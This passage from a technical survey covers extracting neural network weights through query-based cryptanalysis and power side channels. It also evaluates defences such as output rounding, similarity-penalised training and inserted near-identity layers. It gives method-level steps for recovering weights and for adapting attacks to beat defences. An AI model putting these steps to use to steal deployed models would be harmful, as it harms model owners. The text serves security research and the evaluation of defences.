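1. The attacker finds one input at which the neuron is active and one at which it is inactive.
2. A binary search between them finds a critical point of that neuron, whether or not the label changes.
3. At each critical point, the attacker calculates the previous layer's outputs from the weights already recovered, which gives one linear equation for the signature.
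4. The recordings show which side is active, so the attacker also knows the sign.

In the two-input classifier from the section on labels, the decision boundary never meets the second neuron's crease, but an attacker with a suitable antenna could still find the crease.

With these measurements, the attacker no longer has to group critical points or vote on signs, which removes two of the three problems that a wide layer causes. The third, the shortage of control, remains. In the example with 100 inputs and 400 first-layer neurons, the attacker still has to search in at least four linear regions for each second-layer neuron. But the attacker knows that every point belongs to the same neuron, so width makes the attack longer without making it ambiguous.

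Coqueret and colleagues tested the method on networks that used 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. They extracted a fully connected network with 1.7 million parameters and a shortened version of MobileNetv1, a convolutional network for small devices. The copies matched the originals' predictions on 93.2% and 88.4% of inputs, respectively. Inputs designed to fool the copies also fooled the originals 96.7% and 95.8% of the time.

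The attacker needs physical access to the device while it runs the network, and must know the architecture. This is realistic for a camera or a household appliance with a microcontroller, the kind of chip used for MobileNetv1. The attack doesn't apply to a network that a company runs on its own servers.

### Reading weights from power consumption

Qaiss and colleagues studied a different physical attack, which tries to recover each weight directly from a chip's power consumption. The chip computes a neuron's weighted sum by multiplying each input by its weight and adding the products to a running total one at a time. Each addition flips some bits in memory, and each flip uses a little power. For each weight, the attacker tries every possible value, calculates how many bits would flip for many inputs, and keeps the value whose predictions best match the measured power. The running total depends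 on the earlier weights, so the attacker recovers the weights in order.

Cryptographers use this method to extract secret keys. In simulations without any noise, it needs fewer than ten recordings, or traces, to recover a key of the AES cipher. Qaiss and colleagues ran the same kind of simulation on three trained CIFAR-10 classifiers that use 16-bit numbers:

| Network | Layers | Weights | Traces needed to match the original's accuracy |
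|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | not reached with 200,000 |

Depth seems to matter much more than size, since VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have almost the same number of weights. The outputs of deeper layers vary less from one input to the next, so the attacker has less information to distinguish candidate weights. Width was not the obstacle, since the small network's first layer has almost 11 neurons per input and was the easiest layer to recover.

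Weight sharing also helped here, because a kernel uses the same weights at many positions and the attacker can choose the position with the most varied inputs for each weight. With this choice, 40,000 traces were enough to extract a VGG-11 copy that matched the original's accuracy, but they were not enough when the attacker used one fixed position.

Recovering the exact weights was harder than matching the accuracy. Even with 150,000 noise-free traces, errors remained in several layers of the small network, partly because 16-bit rounding makes neighbouring weight values look the same. Most of these errors did little harm, because later rounding and ReLUs removed many of them. For all three networks, an attacker could also keep the recovered early layers and retrain the rest, which took far fewer labelled images than training from scratch.

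Noise made recovery much less successful. Qaiss and colleagues estimated a realistic noise level from earlier physical measurements of a GPU. At that level, the attack used 12 million traces and recovered only 34% of the first-layer weights of a trained EfficientNet-B0, another image classifier, and under 2% of the second-layer weights.

The results of Coqueret and colleagues are consistent with this, because their attack only has to distinguish two states of each ReLU and then finds the weights by geometry, while power analysis has to identify each weight among thousands of possible values. They also measured a microcontroller, whereas the noise estimate comes from a GPU. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that better measurements and more traces are unlikely to make full recovery practical for large networks without new techniques.

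## Arithmetic precision and defences

Query attacks usually assume 64-bit arithmetic because the attacker measures slopes by subtracting nearly equal outputs. Suppose the attacker queries two inputs 10⁻⁶ apart and the outputs are close to 1. With 64-bit outputs, the rounding error is about 10⁻¹⁶, which becomes a slope error of about 10⁻¹⁰ after dividing by the step. With 32-bit outputs, the rounding error is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the slope error is about 0.1, which is too large to recover weights.

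A longer step would shrink this error but might cross a second neuron's crease. With unlimited precision, the attacker could make steps arbitrarily small. Canales-Martínez and colleagues point out that even 64-bit arithmetic forces the attacker to take steps large enough to switch another neuron by accident.

### How errors grow from layer to layer

Carlini and colleagues found that small steps limit the recovered first-layer weights to about twenty bits of precision, an error of roughly 10⁻⁶. The error grows to about 10⁻⁴ in the second layer. The attack can then fail completely on the third layer because the attacker's calculated inputs to that layer are too far from the real ones.

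The attacker cannot choose the directions in which a deeper layer's input moves, and the available directions may be almost parallel. Small measurement errors can then cause much larger errors in the recovered weights. For example, suppose a neuron has weights (1, 2), and the attacker can cause only the input changes (1, 1) and (1, 1.01). The measured effects are 3 and 3.02, and subtracting them gives 0.01 · w₂ = 0.02, where w₂ is the second weight. If one measurement is off by 10⁻⁶, w₂ is off by 10⁻⁴.

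Coqueret and colleagues saw the same growth in error in their side-channel attack. In the shortened MobileNetv1, the largest weight error rose from 2 × 10⁻⁶ in the first layer to 0.05 in the last hidden layer. When they could locate critical points more precisely than 32-bit data allows, the error rose from about 10⁻¹⁴ to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. More precise arithmetic therefore lets an attacker extract deeper layers, but the error still grows with depth.

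Errors do less harm in a finished copy than during extraction. Qaiss and colleagues tracked wrong values through imperfect copies of their classifiers. Convolutions and max pooling made errors more frequent, while ReLUs and batch normalisation (a step that rescales a layer's values) made them less frequent. For instance, if the true and the wrong value are both negative, the ReLU turns both into zero. These reductions don't help an attacker who is still extracting weights, because every equation for the next layer depends on the wrong weight.

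### Refining each layer before the next

The refinement step in the 2020 attack computes weights from critical points that are far apart, instead of from small steps. For the neuron whose crease is x₁ + 2x₂ = 2, suppose the attacker has found the critical point (2, 0) but estimated the weights as (1, 2.01). The estimate puts another critical point at (−18.1, 10). The attacker searches a short segment around that point and finds the true crease at (−18, 10). The line through (2, 0) and (−18, 10) gives the weights (1, 2). If the search is off by 10⁻⁹, the weight ratio is off by only 10⁻¹⁰, because the two points are 10 apart in x₂.

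In a larger network, the short search sometimes finds another neuron's crease, and a few such points can spoil a least-squares fit. Carlini and colleagues shorten the segments until about half the searches find nothing, since this removes wrong creases faster than right ones. They also use a fitting method that tolerates outliers, and keep the old weights if the new fit fails. They say the step doubles the number of correct bits, up to the limit of the arithmetic. It works only if the attacker already knows the earlier layers precisely.

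In 2026, Abad and colleagues analysed the error in the slope measurement. If each output is off by at most η, the error in a slope measured over an interval of length L is at most 2η/L, so the attacker should use the longest interval that stays inside one linear region. Their method keeps doubling the step and checks at each new endpoint whether the output still changes at the expected rate. They also correct an estimated weight vector by measuring along directions perpendicular to it. If the estimate (1, 2.01) were exact, the slope along (2.01, −1) would not change across the crease. If the true weights are (1, 2), the slope changes by an amount proportional to 2.01 − 2 = 0.01, which reveals the error.

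These refinements depend on the check for leaving the region, which can fail when two regions behave alike in the directions the attacker tests, or when a segment crosses a crease and comes back. At low precision the check also becomes noisy and accepts intervals that cross a crease, which can make the estimate worse. Abad and colleagues identify this check as the main limit on their refinements.

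### Rounding the outputs

If the attack needs precise outputs, the owner of a network could return less precise ones. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues suggested three defences: detecting an attack in progress, adding noise to the computation, and returning only the label. They expected any of these to break their attack but did not test them. Later attacks overcame the label-only defence.

Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja tested a milder restriction in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a 2026 course report from MIT. Their network computes in 64-bit arithmetic but rounds each answer to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 2⁻³¹, the 2020 attack failed in all nine runs, after succeeding in eight of nine without the defence. The outputs changed by about one part in 10¹⁰ on average, which few users would care about. Noman and colleagues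 describe this change as less than 64-bit rounding noise, which seems wrong, since 64-bit numbers are precise to about one part in 10¹⁶.

Rounding the weights instead protects much less. The network with rounded weights is still piecewise linear, so the attacker recovers the rounded weights. The 2020 attack kept working almost perfectly with weights rounded to 16 bits and failed only at 8 bits.

When a network rounds its outputs, a tiny change in the input usually leaves the output unchanged. Noman and colleagues adapted the attack by taking steps long enough to cross many rounded values. In the two-neuron example from the one-layer attack, the output along x₂ = 0 is −3t − 1 between t = −1/3 and t = 2. Suppose the network rounds to the nearest 0.01. At t = 0.701 and t = 0.901 the true outputs are −3.103 and −3.703, and the attacker reads −3.10 and −3.70. Dividing the difference by 0.2 gives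 a slope of −3. Rounding could have made this wrong by at most 0.01/0.2 = 0.05, and a wider interval would reduce that limit.

The program widens the interval until the output has moved by at least 64 rounding steps, which keeps the slope error below about 1.5%. It also checks that the output at the midpoint is halfway between the outputs at the two ends, which suggests that the interval contains no crease. The attacker measures gradients at many points along random lines, subtracts neighbouring gradients to get weight vectors, groups similar vectors, and then searches for the signs. This search is faster than trying every combination, but its running time is still exponential in the number of neurons.

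The table combines three runs on each test network. The 2020 attack ran on 10-15-15-1, 20-10-1 and 40-20-1 networks, and the adapted attack ran on the last two.

| Rounding step | Average relative change in outputs | 2020 attack succeeds | Adapted attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻³¹ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 of 9 | 6 of 6 |
| 2⁻¹⁷ | not reported | not tested | 5 of 6 |
| 2⁻¹⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
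| 2⁻⁷ | 10⁻³ | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 |

Rounding did not stop the adapted attack, but it made the copies much less accurate. Noman and colleagues use a loose standard for success, counting an extraction as useful if the copy's average error is below half the average size of the output. With a step of 2⁻³¹, the best copies had errors of about 10⁻⁴, but the copy of a larger 80-40-1 network was off by 12% and took 7.7 million queries. The 2020 attack extracted an 80-40-20-1 network from unrounded outputs with about 370,000 queries and an error below 10⁻¹².

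The adapted attack fails with coarse rounding because it needs intervals that span many rounding steps while staying inside one linear region. More neurons divide the input space into smaller regions, so rounding may hinder an attacker more when layers are wide. The experiments were too small to show this.

Noman and colleagues conclude that the owner must round to a step of about 2⁻¹⁵ or coarser, and they call a step of 2⁻⁷ safe. One of their results contradicts this. In a single run on the 10-15-15-1 network, whose first layer is expansive, the adapted attack produced copies with 11% to 12% error at steps of 2⁻³¹, 2⁻¹⁵ and 2⁻⁷, and failed only at 2⁻³.

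Label-only attacks suggest a stronger objection to rounding, which Wu and colleagues also raise. A rounded output changes exactly where the true output crosses a threshold between two adjacent rounding levels. An attacker can therefore treat the two sides of a threshold as classes and find the boundary between them by binary search, as precisely as the inputs allow. Coarser rounding leaves fewer thresholds, but an attacker can locate each one just as precisely. In principle, label-only attacks then apply, though they need many more queries.

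Random noise in the answers would blur the thresholds. Noman and colleagues did not test this, but point out that an attacker can average repeated answers if the noise is independent and has mean zero. Cutting the noise by a factor of 1,000 takes about a million repetitions of each query, so noise could still be useful together with a limit on queries. They suggest combining rounding with query limits, because their attack uses so many queries.

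### Training neurons to be alike

Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, train the neurons in a layer to have similar weights and leave the outputs exact. Signature recovery relies on crossing one neuron's crease at a time. If two neurons have almost the same weights, their creases nearly coincide, and a step across one may also cross the other. The attacker would then measure c₁w₁ + c₂w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the two weight vectors and c₁ and c₂ are the neurons' effects on the output.

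To make neurons alike, Kurian and Aysu add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ · Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

The sum runs over pairs of neurons in the same layer, and λ controls how strongly training pulls them together. The penalty can be applied to the first layer alone, because an attacker who gets that layer wrong cannot calculate the inputs to the next. The defence adds no computation when the network runs.

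Kurian and Aysu tested 13 networks with 784 inputs and 8 to 128 neurons per hidden layer. Without the defence, the attack extracted each one in 14 minutes to 4 hours. With it, the attack had not extracted any of them when the experiment ended after 48 hours. On the seven networks trained on MNIST, the defence changed accuracy by between −0.92 and +0.83 percentage points.

The explanation for this success is incomplete. If the two neurons are identical, c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ is still a multiple of w₁, so the attacker gets the right signature and can merge the two neurons. Similar neurons could cause trouble only if they switch together but differ enough to make the recovered signature wrong.

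Training can also lower the penalty without making the neurons more alike. Dividing all first-layer weights and biases by 10 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged but makes the penalty 100 times smaller. In one protected network, Kurian and Aysu found first-layer weights between −0.2 and 0.2, compared with −2.5 to 2.5 without the defence. Rescaling of this kind may explain some of the difference.

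Kurian and Aysu also calculate a probability of attack success, the chance that a random input falls between two neurons' creases. For one network, the defence lowered it from 0.74 to 0.0017. But attackers locate each crease by binary search and then take steps far smaller than the gap between creases, so they do not rely on random inputs landing there.

### How the defence failed

In November 2026, Wu and colleagues checked whether similar neurons switch together. In six protected networks, they tested 1,571 directions around each critical point that the attack found. No step of 10⁻⁴·⁵ or less crossed two first-layer creases. At 10⁻⁴, 15 of about 300,000 steps did so in one network, and none did in the others. Double crossings appeared in all six networks only at steps of 10⁻³. The attacker could therefore still measure each neuron separately.

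The attack had failed at the next step, when it grouped measurements by neuron. Its grouping rule, a version of the one in the 2020 attack, links two measurements if enough of their rescaled entries agree. With 784 inputs, about ten matching entries are enough, however much the rest differ. Measurements from similar neurons often pass this test, and a single false link can merge two neurons. In the protected networks with two hidden layers, every first-layer neuron was part of a wrong group. In the widest of these networks, with 64 neurons per layer, the program made 50,074 false links. It made none in the unprotected networks.

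Wu and colleagues' replacement, SimBreak, compares all the entries at once. Suppose two measurements are (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 4, 6, 2). The first three entries are in the same proportion, so a rule that needs only three matches would accept the pair. SimBreak finds the scale factor, 0.6, that brings the second vector closest to the first. The remaining difference is 53% as long as the first vector, so the measurements come from different neurons. Two measurements of the same neuron would leave almost no difference. SimBreak then applies the same factor to the biases, which separates neurons whose creases are parallel but in different places.

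With this one change, recovery of first-layer signatures rose from 0% to 100% in all six networks. The largest relative error was 2⁻²²·³, or about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Recovery required about 27 to 200 critical points per network.

Wu and colleagues did not recover the signs or the later layers. Signs could be harder to recover, because Foerster and colleagues found that the Neuron Wiggle can give the wrong sign with high confidence when neurons are close together. These networks have 784 inputs and at most 64 first-layer neurons, so the attacker can instead use the sign test from the one-layer attack, although the attacker must move the input further if neurons are similar. That test would not work on an expansive first layer, so similar neurons might protect a wide layer better than a narrow one, but neither paper tested the defence on an expansive layer.

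### Adding layers that do almost nothing

Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga (2020), in *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models*, add creases to the network instead of hiding the existing ones. They insert a small convolutional network between two layers and train it to return its input almost unchanged. The predictions stay nearly the same, but the attacker also has to deal with the added creases.

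Chabanne and colleagues train the inserted network to return its input plus a fixed random pattern, because a ReLU network can return its input exactly without ever switching. For example, ReLU(x + 100) − 100 equals x whenever x is above −100, so its crease lies where the attacker is unlikely to find it. They also keep the inserted network's biases small or remove them, so that it cannot shift its creases out of the attacker's reach.

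On versions of LeNet trained on MNIST, the defence changed accuracy little in most cases, although in the worst case accuracy fell from 99.11% to 96.64%. The test for whether the creases had moved used images designed to fool the original network. The share that no longer fooled the protected network ranged from 12% to 43%. This shows that the decision boundary changed, but a changed boundary may be just as easy to extract.

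Chabanne and colleagues did not run an extraction attack. Wu and colleagues review rounding and Train to Defend, which they call the first dedicated defence, but do not mention Chabanne and colleagues' method. The layers it inserts are still ReLU layers, so an attacker who wants a functionally equivalent copy can extract them like any others without knowing which ones are extra. Their main effect is probably to make the network deeper, which makes extraction harder.

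The inserted layers are also wide. They take 256 inputs, and the first has 512 neurons if the layers pad the image to keep its size. But these neurons share only two kernels, which have 52 weights and biases in total, so the width should protect them no better than it protected LeNet-5's first layer.

### Widening a layer on purpose

Since wide layers leave an attacker with too little control over the layers that follow, an owner might widen a layer just to prevent extraction. Carlini and colleagues did not include this among the defences they suggested in 2020, and the papers on rounding, similar neurons and identity layers neither propose nor test it. Kurian and Aysu mention a related 2020 defence by Szentannai and colleagues, which adds "deceptive neurons" to a network, and object that such defences increase running time or memory use.

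Some ways of widening a layer would not hinder extraction. If the owner split the neuron 2·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) into two copies, each with an outgoing weight of 1, the attacker would still see one crease with the same change of slope, and would recover one neuron equivalent to the pair. Two identical neurons with opposite outgoing weights would cancel and leave no crease. For the extra width to matter, the new neurons need creases of their own, which in practice means training a wider network. Doubling a fully connected layer's width doubles the number of weights leading into and out of it.

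A useful experiment would train networks that differ only in the width of one layer and attack them with a program designed for wide layers, which would group four or more critical points at a time and combine measurements from many linear regions. The failure of a program that compares points only in pairs would be weak evidence that width prevents extraction, since both rounding and Train to Defend looked secure until someone adapted the attack.
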